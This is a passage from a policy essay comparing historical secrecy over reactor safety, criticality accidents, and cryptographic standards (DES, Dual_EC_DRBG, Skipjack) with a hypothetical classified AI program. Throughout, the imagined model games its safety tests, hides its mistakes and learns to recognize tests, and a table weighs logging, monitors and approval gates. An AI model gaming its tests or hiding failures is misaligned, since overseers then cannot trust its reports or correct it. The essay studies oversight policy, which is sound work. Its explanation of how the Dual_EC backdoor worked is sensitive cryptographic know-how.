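By 1959 the AEC had declassified all its information on civilian nuclear power, according to later Energy Department figures. It had also released some military reactor technology in 1957, which was useful because much of the research behind the common type of power station had been done for the Navy. But it kept processing details secret for military reactors and for production reactors, which make material for bombs. At the end of 1972, naval propulsion, weapons and isotope separation were among the few programs that still had much secrecy.

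The reason for naval secrecy is that an enemy who knew how a submarine's reactor could fail might try to make it fail. In 1997, an Energy Department review group agreed that officials should protect information that would help adversaries exploit weaknesses in military reactors. For other health and safety information, the group proposed classifying it only when national security clearly outweighed the public's need to know, a test the Tolman committee had not considered half a century earlier.

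A guide that took effect in 1960 left nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium unclassified so that the power industry could use it. Quist points out that people could also use this technology to separate plutonium for weapons.

Reviewing documents quickly also led to mistakes. Between 1971 and 1978 the AEC and its successors reviewed about 2.8 million documents and declassified about half. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly one per person per minute, assuming eight-hour days. In 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a report containing weapon design secrets in the open section of the laboratory's library. The next year the same visitor found another while looking for documents that might help the defense in the *Progressive* case.

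The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 6% of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. That would be about 14,000 documents from the 33-day review alone. The Energy Department responded by protecting everything from the 1970s program as if it were still classified until it could be rechecked. This might have worked for paper copies in libraries, but it would almost certainly fail for an AI paper that people had already downloaded.

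### WASH-740 and its update

While Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad a reactor accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission answered in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its report number. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out the effects of the worst possible accident at a typical 500-megawatt reactor. In this accident, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and then the emergency cooling and the containment both failed.

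*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the worst case for a reactor accident was estimated at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Time magazine also gave the estimated number of injured, 43,000. The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per year for each reactor, although it admitted that nobody knew the exact figure. The Reactor Safeguard Committee had used the same number in 1950, when it was worried about explosions at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington. It said it would be reassured if someone could show that the chance of disaster was only one in a million, but General Electric, which ran the reactors, had too little operating experience and computing power to do so.

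In 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update WASH-740, hoping for better news. But reactors had become larger and held more radioactive material, so Brookhaven's estimates of the damage were even worse. The AEC then tried to show that such accidents were very unlikely. One set of calculations, by the contractor Planning Research Corporation, was alarming, and another was very optimistic. The AEC's own regulatory staff considered both useless. The table compares them with the 1957 poll and a later study.

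| Estimate | Chance of a major accident, per reactor per year | Average for 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of experts, 1957 | About 1 in 1 million | One every 1,000 years |
| Planning Research Corporation, mid-1960s | Up to 1 in 500 | Up to two a year |
| Second estimate, mid-1960s | 1 in 100 million or less | One every 100,000 years, or fewer |
| Draft Reactor Safety Study, 1974 | About 1 in 17,000 | One every 17 years |

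The last figure is not strictly comparable, because it includes serious accidents that would do little harm outside the plant.

The AEC did not publish the update. It refused requests from opponents of nuclear power, and when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked, it refused again but promised a new study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. The AEC's leaders decided they had no choice but to release the update, which put the death toll of a worst-case accident at perhaps 45,000.

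The AEC left its update to WASH-740 unpublished because it feared the reaction, not because of secrecy law. Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes that the update was "not secret". The subject had been open for years, and WASH-740 itself was public. Critics of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 so often that the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". The AEC could not easily ignore such criticism. Congress had made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating it, as Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*.

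The AEC's one respectable reason to hesitate was that, without a credible estimate of the odds, readers might have mistaken an extremely rare accident for a likely one. But it could have published the damage estimates with a warning about this, as it had in 1957. Outside experts could then have worked on the probabilities, which the AEC could not estimate itself.

Demands for the update eventually led to better research. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study, and some officials hoped it would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey was less sure, and joked that he was against the study if it showed even one death. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of separate parts can combine to cause an accident. Engineers had used them on missiles since 1962.

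The team expected to confirm the old figure of one in a million. In its August 1974 draft, it estimated that an accident was almost 60 times more likely than that, but that the consequences would be low. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the spectacular accidents that designers had prepared for. The study had serious flaws, and outside critics attacked it so effectively that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in early 1979. Later that year, the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania showed that Rasmussen's team had identified some of the right weaknesses. If the AEC had published the update in 1965, engineers might have started looking for these weaknesses sooner, though with less operating data.

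### Savannah River and the criticality reviews

The Savannah River Plant in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The government owned it, and the chemical company DuPont operated it. No private company was planning to buy a reactor like those at Savannah River, so nobody outside the weapons program had a commercial reason to ask how they failed.

In August 1988, operators tried to restart the P-reactor at Savannah River after a shutdown of several months. According to Time's *Big Trouble at Savannah River*, they did not realize that material left in the core was decaying, and they could not keep the reactor going. They tried again the next day and caused an abnormal jump in power. Physics Today reported in September that the operators should have pushed in the control rods, which slow the reaction, but instead pulled them further out. A DuPont official said that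 a tragedy might have resulted if the reactor had been running at higher power.

GAO's *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (1988) criticized both the operation of the reactor and the reporting of problems. The operators did not tell their managers or the Energy Department about the restart problem until the reactor had shut itself down, and they told the department about the power increase only the next day. The department then ordered that the reactor stay shut down until DuPont had dealt with the department's concerns about safety and communication.

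Investigators soon found that this was a long-standing practice, and they released dozens of memos and reports about earlier incidents. According to Physics Today, top officials in the weapons agencies had routinely been unaware of the plant's troubles since it opened in 1953, and apparently only local and regional managers knew.

Fort Freedom's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, a statement on a partisan website, disputes this account and calls the August event trivial. It says the plant had kept a formal system for reporting reactor incidents since 1967, had sent the Energy Department summaries twice a year and had recently shared information with the media. Both accounts could be largely true if the reports stayed in the department's local office and senior officials in Washington did not learn of the incidents.

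Some safety records from elsewhere at the plant had also come out before 1988. IEER (2012), a nonprofit research institute, has posted a 1986 study that used more than 14,000 summaries of accidents, spills and equipment failures at the plant's waste tanks. An environmental group had obtained some of the records through information requests in 1981. But the Energy Department and DuPont still withheld the monthly technical reports and the detailed measurements of contamination. Formal classification is therefore only part of the reason so much went unpublished, because officials could have released many of the records but had little reason to.

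The lack of outside attention probably made the plant less safe. In the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Savannah River*, a former Senate investigator recalls arguing that secrecy had spared the weapons plants "outside pressures for improvement". The investigator was a critic of the plants, but the GAO's findings suggest the same. According to a 1991 article in Physics Today, the worst conceivable accident there might have been of the same order of magnitude as Chernobyl, although far less likely.

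Los Alamos did much better with criticality accidents, in which a chain reaction starts by itself and releases a burst of radiation. This can happen when people put too much plutonium or enriched uranium together, or use a container of the wrong shape. In 1967 the laboratory published William Stratton's *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, which describes the known cases and their causes. *Criticality Accidents*, a shorter AEC summary from about the same period, covers 25 accidents and six deaths. More than half of these accidents happened during experiments.

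Stratton and Smith (1989) revised *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, and McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) revised it again. The 2000 edition describes 60 accidents, including newly added Russian cases, and had three American and three Russian authors. According to the official abstract, *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2000), the edition reports, where the facts are available, how the power changed, how much energy each accident released, what harm it did and what caused it. A new section sets out lessons from accidents in processing plants. The American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division calls this edition the most authoritative account of the subject.

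The laboratory could share the cause and lesson of an accident without opening all its original files. The catalogue *Los Alamos National Laboratory* lists a March 1951 report, "A study of an accidental radiation burst", that the laboratory approved for public release only in November 1995. By then, workers elsewhere had been able to read Stratton's review for 28 years. Its summary was enough for most of them, although anyone who doubted Stratton's explanation would have needed the original measurements.

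Los Alamos and Savannah River both belonged to the weapons complex and were subject to the same secrecy law. The main difference seems to have been that someone at Los Alamos wrote for readers outside the site. The review had an obvious audience because workers at many plants and laboratories handled fissile material and could cause the same kind of accident.

### How far the reactor case applies to AI

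The nuclear industry could not build power stations without the government's reactor data, and it knew the data existed. AI companies already know how to build advanced models, so they depend much less on the government. They would want a warning about a dangerous training step, but they cannot lobby for a report they do not know exists. Pressure for release would therefore probably be weaker than in the 1950s, unless it came from the program's staff or members of Congress.

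Reactor safety was also fairly easy to separate from weapons, because a power reactor and a bomb are different machines. Officials could declassify most reactor files while keeping bomb files secret. They could not divide AI research this way, because a classified model may be nearly the same as a commercial one.

Criticality accidents are a closer comparison in this respect. An accidental chain reaction in a tank depends on the same physics as a bomb, yet Los Alamos could explain what people had done wrong without explaining how to build a weapon. A classified AI program could likewise publish a list of failures, with the circumstances and general cause of each, and leave out the training details. This would work less well when the cause was itself a secret method. The staff would also have to notice the failures. Detectors can pick up the radiation from a criticality accident, but the model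 in the imagined program hides its mistakes and passes its tests.

AI developers could not count on the timing that helped the nuclear industry. The first bulk review began almost ten years after the Tolman committee met, but much of the safety knowledge still reached companies before their reactors could hurt anyone. The Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania did not start up until December 1957, and most earlier reactors were government machines on isolated sites. By contrast, more than a billion people already use AI, and the company in the example is weeks from finishing its model.

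The United States also had a foreign policy reason to publish reactor data, because Eisenhower wanted other countries to use peaceful nuclear technology. A government that built AI in secret to stay ahead of a rival would have a reason to withhold its research.

Without outside customers or readers, a secret AI program could easily come to resemble Savannah River. A contractor might carefully record a model's failures and report them to a local government office that never passes them on. Senior officials could then expand the system's use without knowing how often it had misbehaved.

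Access permits like the AEC's could help the company in the example sooner than declassification would. If an official lowered the failure report from Secret to Confidential, the company's safety team could read it after a fairly quick background check, and the company could drop the training step. But the team could not legally warn other developers, each of which would need its own permit. University researchers and people who give their models away would probably be the last to get permits.

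## Publishing a safeguard without its explanation

A government can release a protective measure and keep the reason secret. Officials running the imagined program might tell every AI developer to drop the faulty training step, without describing the model that misbehaved. A company could then make the change before finishing its own model, and a rival would learn less than from a full report. But the company would have to trust the government's claim that the step was faulty without seeing the evidence.

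The US government has given unexplained advice like this before, mostly about encryption. Much of it came from the NSA, which both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. When the NSA recommends an encryption method with an odd feature, outsiders can suspect either that the feature makes the encryption stronger or that it lets the agency decrypt messages.

### The Data Encryption Standard

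In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted one, the NSA reviewed it, and in 1977 the bureau published it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Banks soon relied on it. DES scrambles data 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, with a secret 56-bit key. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the data, then uses eight substitution tables that each replace six bits with four. The tables are the only part of DES that an attacker can't undo with simple algebra, so the cipher's security depends on them. The bureau published every entry in the tables but did not explain how IBM had chosen them.

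Outside cryptographers knew that the NSA had been involved, and some suspected a hidden weakness. Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford studied the tables in 1976 and found patterns that chance would not have produced, some of which seemed to strengthen the cipher and others to weaken it. They also worried that the key was too short. Diffie and Hellman estimated in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977) that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

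The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and reported in an unclassified 1978 summary that the NSA had not tampered with the design of the Data Encryption Standard, but had helped indirectly with its substitution tables and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The committee kept the evidence secret, so people who distrusted the NSA had to take the committee's word for its findings.

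The explanation for the tables began to emerge in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets someone to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen positions, and studies how the differences change. DES mixes in the key with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If $a$ and $b$ are the two pieces of data and $k$ is the key, then

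$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The key cancels out when the two inputs to a table are compared, so the attacker knows how they differ without knowing the key. If the table turns that difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can guess the difference entering the next round, and continue this way almost to the last round. The attacker can then work out parts of the key from the pairs that behave as predicted.

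Each guess may be wrong, so the odds get worse with every round. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found for DES survives two rounds about once in 234 tries. Their attack on the full cipher needs it to survive six times in a row:

$$\left(\frac{1}{234}\right)^6 \approx 2^{-47}$$

The attacker would need about $2^{47}$ chosen messages, or 140 trillion, which is too many to collect in practice. Biham and Shamir estimated that about two million would have been enough if IBM had filled the tables at random, so the suspicious patterns had made this attack some 67 million times harder.

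Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that this was deliberate. The team knew about the attack by 1974. One of its rules allowed no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs with a given input difference to produce the same output difference. IBM kept the rules secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and cost the United States some of its lead in cryptography.

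The secrecy presumably protected the NSA's ability to read messages in ciphers whose designers did not know about the attack. DES protected its users whether or not they understood the attack, but other designers kept producing vulnerable ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir broke its eight-round version with a few thousand chosen messages. An AI program that released a repaired training method without a warning would likewise protect only the developers who switched to that method.

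The NSA's reassurance about the key was less sound. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had originally wanted an even shorter key, of 48 bits. Outsiders could tell by arithmetic that the key was too short, but they were wrong about the tables because judging those required knowledge of the secret attack.

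### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

The generator uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together by a special rule. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but cryptographers believed that nobody could practically recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number $s_i$. At each step it produces an output $r_i$ and a new secret number:

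$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)$$

Here $x$ means the first coordinate of a point. The generator also drops 16 bits of each output, which an attacker can restore by trying all 65,536 possibilities.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. That person can see an output, recover the point $s_i Q$, and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(s_i Q) = s_i(dQ) = s_i P$$

The first coordinate of the result is the generator's next secret number, and anyone who has that number can compute all the generator's later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short conference talk in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing $d$, and the standard did not explain where $Q$ came from.

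The NSA could have ruled out a back door without revealing any secret by feeding a public phrase into a standard scrambling function and using the result to pick $Q$, so that nobody would know $d$. In 2004 emails that NIST later released, a contractor working on the standard wrote that the NSA had rejected such an idea and that the contractor could not discuss it publicly.

In September 2013, news organizations reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later removed it from its recommendations. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never admitted to a back door, and nobody has published $d$. The evidence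 for a back door is circumstantial, but most cryptographers find it convincing.

The design also endangered people the NSA presumably wanted to protect. In 2012, intruders changed $Q$ in the firewall software of Juniper Networks, an American company that used the same generator. They could probably decrypt its customers' traffic until Juniper found the change in 2015.

In both cases, outsiders had a complete public algorithm, some unexplained numbers and reason to suspect the NSA. Their suspicion was justified for Dual EC and mostly mistaken for DES. They could not judge either algorithm by the agency's reputation, because the NSA had reasons to strengthen American codes and to weaken foreign ones, and Americans and foreigners would use the same standard. Studying the algorithm longer helped only partly. Shumow and Ferguson could show that a back door was possible, but not that it existed.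 It took 13 years for the strength of the DES tables to become clear, and the company in the imagined case has a few weeks.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. His administration also wanted Soviet weapons to have locks, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans as an unauthorized American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar.

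The United States disclosed that the locks existed and what they were for, but kept the designs secret. That was probably enough, since Soviet engineers could build their own. It is hard to tell how much the disclosure influenced them, but the United States gave up very little by making it.

Pakistan was a harder case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, The New York Times, 2007) reported that the administration had spent almost $100 million on help such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. It did not share the locks, though some officials wanted to. Others cited legal restrictions and feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. A good lock is built deep into a weapon, so its design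 reveals something about how the weapon works.

Pakistani officials were also cautious, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch that could disable their weapons. They would have needed to see the design to rule that out, and the United States would not show it to them. Pakistan says that it has built its own locks, but outsiders can't check how well they work.

Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989) describes another method, which the United States used with France in the 1970s. French weapons scientists explained what they were planning, and American officials told them whether they were on the right track. Staff of a secret AI program could similarly review a company's list of suspected problems and tell it which one to investigate. This would help only a company that had already thought of the right problem.

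### The December 2026 encryption warning

On December 2, NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The announcement said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but it did not name a company, an algorithm or a method. Most of it was practical advice, such as listing the encryption in every system and planning to replace equipment that operators can't update.

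*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of December 6 that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, describes warnings that AI companies had been giving the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. Axios also reported that the administration had secretly rejected or pulled back several AI models, without giving the reasons.

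Experts began working out the hidden finding within hours. In a longer document, the NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms. The cryptographer Valsorda noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concluded that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) drew a similar conclusion and added that AI had apparently made no progress on factoring. But Garrett cautioned in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not prove that it is weak.

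The advice seems to have revealed roughly where the weakness was, but not how to exploit it. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) observed that no public paper explained what was wrong with the curves. Even so, knowing where to look would help a rival with strong AI models. An instruction to drop one training step would give a similar hint about a secret AI program.

The missing explanation also confused the people who were supposed to act. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the NSA did not say whether its warning concerned anything beyond what was already public. On the day of the warning, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, head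 of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed but could not give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Prince telling people to assume that RSA was affected too, which went further than the NSA had. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he soon fell back on recommending the agency's guidelines. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to interpret the warnings.

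Old suspicions of the NSA also returned. Wang (2026) argued in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the agency had known about the weakness for years and kept quiet so it could keep reading messages. The main evidence is that in 2015 the NSA dropped the 256-bit curve from its recommended list and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. At the time, it cited quantum computers as the reason. Wang's theory is speculation, but the NSA can't easily disprove it without explaining what it knew and when.

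Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a second opinion on the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on December 3 that it was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published attack, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. His statement should reassure people who trust the agency, but it did not give outside cryptographers any details they could check.

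Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and said they would not publish their methods. They also said they were bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The earlier migration is better evidence than another assurance, because a company is unlikely to spend so much on a danger it has made up.

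This advice was easier to accept on trust than Dual_EC_DRBG for two other reasons. NIST had developed the new standards over several years in an open process, so people who doubted the reason for hurrying could still examine what the NSA wanted them to adopt. Many organizations also had to switch anyway. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that new national security purchases had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, and that the government had already moved its own deadline for finishing the transition from 2035 to 2030.

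People could still reasonably doubt the replacements. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the advice because the new algorithms are all relatively young. A user who doubts a new method can run it together with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both. Valsorda noted that the NSA now explicitly allowed one such hybrid, contrary to its earlier recommendations.

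### Alignment measures that developers could use on trust

Developers could accept an unexplained alignment measure on similar grounds if it adds to their existing protections and they can see everything it does. A measure that replaces a protection, or contains parts they can't inspect, needs evidence.

| Measure | Could developers use it on trust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs where the model can't edit them or switch them off | Yes | Developers can see what the change does, and they give up no other protection |
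| Require a person to approve certain actions | Yes, at least for a while | It costs time, but developers can easily reverse it |
| Run an extra safety test | Yes, but only as an addition | A failure is worth investigating, but a pass means little if developers don't know what the test detects |
| Drop a training step | Perhaps temporarily | It may be expensive, and whatever replaces the step could have faults of its own |
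| Add a monitoring model supplied by the government | Only alongside existing monitors | It might miss some kinds of misbehavior, by accident or by design |
| Train on a dataset supplied by the government | No | Reading the data would not reliably show what a model will learn from it |
| Stop an existing test, or treat a given score as safe | No | Developers would lose a protection without knowing why |

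The company in the imagined case faces the fourth of these decisions. It might suspect that officials wanted to slow it down to help a competitor, especially if they had also briefed the competitor. It could train two small models, one with the step and one without, and compare them, but both might pass its tests, as the program's model did. If the government added one sentence saying that the step can teach models to recognize tests, the company would know what to look for and learn little else about the program.

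Unexplained fixes are riskier in AI than they were in DES. The cipher's tables work identically in every machine, so IBM had to get them right only once. A fix for one AI model may fail on another, and without an explanation, developers would not know which conditions it depends on. Developers also change their training methods often, so a sensible fix could become useless within months, and only people who knew the reason for it would notice.

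The government could make a training dataset easier to trust by publishing a recipe and letting each developer produce the data with its own model. This is similar to the remedy that the NSA refused for $Q$, and it would make it much harder for anyone to plant something in selected examples. However, the recipe might be a capability secret, as it could be in Anthropic's work on blackmail. In that case, the government might show the evidence to a few outsiders, as it did with its secret Skipjack cipher in 1993.

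The program could also promise to publish the explanation by a certain date. Coppersmith's account appeared 20 years after IBM learned of the attack, and four years after Biham and Shamir published it, which left no reason to keep it secret. Developers might need only a few months to stop using the faulty training step. Once the explanation was published, outside researchers could check whether the advice had been right.

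## Cleared outside reviewers who report in public

A government can give a few outside reviewers security clearances so they can study secret evidence and publish their conclusions without revealing it. In the imagined program, a handful of alignment researchers could study the model that games its safety tests, then tell every developer whether the warning about the training step was sound. Unlike the reactor access permits of the 1950s, this would help people who have no clearance. But those people would have to trust the reviewers and trust that officials had shown them the right material.

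### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a new encryption chip, called Clipper, for telephones and computers. It would scramble conversations with Skipjack, a secret cipher the NSA had designed. The government would hold a key to every chip, split between two agencies. At the start of each conversation, the chip would send a block of data called the law enforcement access field (LEAF), which contained an encrypted copy of the key to that conversation. Investigators with wiretap authority could combine the two halves of the chip's key and use it to recover the conversation key.

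Because Skipjack was classified, outside cryptographers could not tell whether the NSA had built in a weakness. The president therefore directed that respected experts from outside the government be allowed to see the cipher and report publicly on it. NIST invited 11 people, who had to get clearances and agree not to reveal how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the other five published their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

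Some of the five had ties to the government or the project. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. Stephen Kent, of the contractor BBN, already knew some of the NSA's secret ciphers. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), David Maher of AT&T was working on a telephone device that used the chip, and the government had agreed to buy many of them. Dorothy Denning taught at Georgetown University, and Walter Tuchman worked for the company Amperif. Such ties are hard to avoid because people who understand secret work have often done some themselves.

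The reviewers had excellent access. Skipjack's designer described the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how its staff had tried to break the cipher. The five met for three days in June and three in July at a computing center run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, and worked separately in between. Denning ran tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, with help from the agency's programmers and suggestions from Martin Hellman, who had questioned the DES tables in 1976. The report appeared on July 28, about five weeks after the first meeting.

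Brickell and colleagues reached three conclusions. The first was that nobody would soon be able to break Skipjack by trying every key. Its 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so there were $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after

$$24 \times 1.5 = 36 \text{ years}$$

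The arithmetic was right, but DES turned out to be a poor benchmark. The reviewers chose it because nobody had shown that they could break it, but five years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke it in 56 hours. At the same rate, searching Skipjack's keys would still have taken more than 100,000 years.

Their second conclusion was that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut, meaning an attack much faster than trying every key. This conclusion rested largely on the NSA's own work. The reviewers admitted that they did not have time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's, which would have taken many years of labor, so they mostly examined how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of people had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The reviewers also ran some tests of their own, including one for differential cryptanalysis, and found no weakness.

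Third, the reviewers concluded that Skipjack would remain strong even if everyone knew how it worked. They still thought it had to stay classified, both because it used design techniques from the ciphers that protected government secrets and because people who knew the cipher could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but sent no usable LEAF.

### Blaze's discovery and the 1998 release

The reviewers also heard about the LEAF, but they left it for a later report because parts of the key-recovery system were unfinished. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in the LEAF without access to the classified details. NSA staff had come to the laboratories to answer questions, and they later gave Blaze a test card with a chip from the same family and agreed that Blaze could publish the results.

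A chip would not decrypt a conversation until it had received a valid LEAF. The block was 128 bits long, made up of a 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit encrypted conversation key and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip did not know the sender's chip key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted conversation key was genuine. It could only test the checksum, and a random block had a chance of passing of

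$$\frac{1}{2^{16}} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}$$

A caller could therefore have a chip test random blocks until one passed, then send that one. The receiving phone would accept it, and Skipjack would still encrypt the call, but investigators would find nothing useful in the block.

The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would let two people hide a conversation from law enforcement but would not let a third party read anyone's messages. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while letting police benefit from lawful wiretaps. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung reported further attacks on Clipper.

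The flaw undermined one of the five reviewers' reasons for secrecy, because Blaze had shown how to escape the wiretaps with an ordinary chip while Skipjack was still classified. It did not contradict what they had said about the cipher. The review also could not settle the main political objection to Clipper, that the government should not hold everyone's keys. AT&T was the only company that made a full product based on the system.

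The NSA published Skipjack on June 24, 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. In *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) described what they had learned in a week. Skipjack uses the XOR operation 320 times to encrypt a block. They could break a version with three of those operations removed, using 512 chosen messages and about a million steps. The following year, three of the same researchers published an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key.

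Neither attack broke the full cipher, so the reviewers' second conclusion still held. But the attacks suggest that Skipjack had a rather small margin of safety. Outsiders could not have learned this from the 1993 report and had to wait five years to find out for themselves.

### The Drell panel

In the spring of 1990, the US nuclear weapons laboratories recommended that the Air Force stop loading a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, onto bombers on runway alert. A fire or a collision with another aircraft might have scattered the warhead's plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. The laboratories also wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. Von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* recounts that the House Armed Services Committee responded by setting up its own panel of three physicists. Sidney Drell of Stanford, who led the panel, and Charles Townes of Berkeley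 had long advised the government. The third member, John Foster, had directed Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories.

Congress chose these reviewers, whereas NIST had chosen those for Skipjack. The secretary of energy promised full cooperation, and the committee let the panel decide what it needed to see. The panel received formal briefings and visited a Navy submarine base and an Air Force bomber base, but had no opportunity to visit Army weapons in the field. It finished in December 1990. The public version, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), left out a classified section on individual weapons and a classified appendix, which Congress received separately.

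The public version was still quite specific. Until about 1987, the laboratories had simulated warhead accidents in only two dimensions. Faster computers then made three-dimensional simulations possible, which showed that accidental nuclear explosions were a greater risk for some warheads than anyone had believed. Only 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, which Sandia had developed in 1972, and only 25% had the newer explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. People had repeatedly raised concerns about the SRAM-A since 1974.

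The panel even published how much military capability the Navy would lose by making its new Trident II missile safer. The missile's warheads used the older explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate in a loading accident. With the safer explosive, the missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, lose perhaps 10% of its range, or use somewhat less powerful warheads. A safer fuel in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4%. Members of Congress could weigh these choices without knowing how to build the warhead.

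The panel was also frank about what nobody could prove. The electrical safety system has two separate switches called strong links. Tests over a wide range of accidents suggested that each would fail less than once in a thousand times, so if the failures are independent, both would fail less than once in a million times:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

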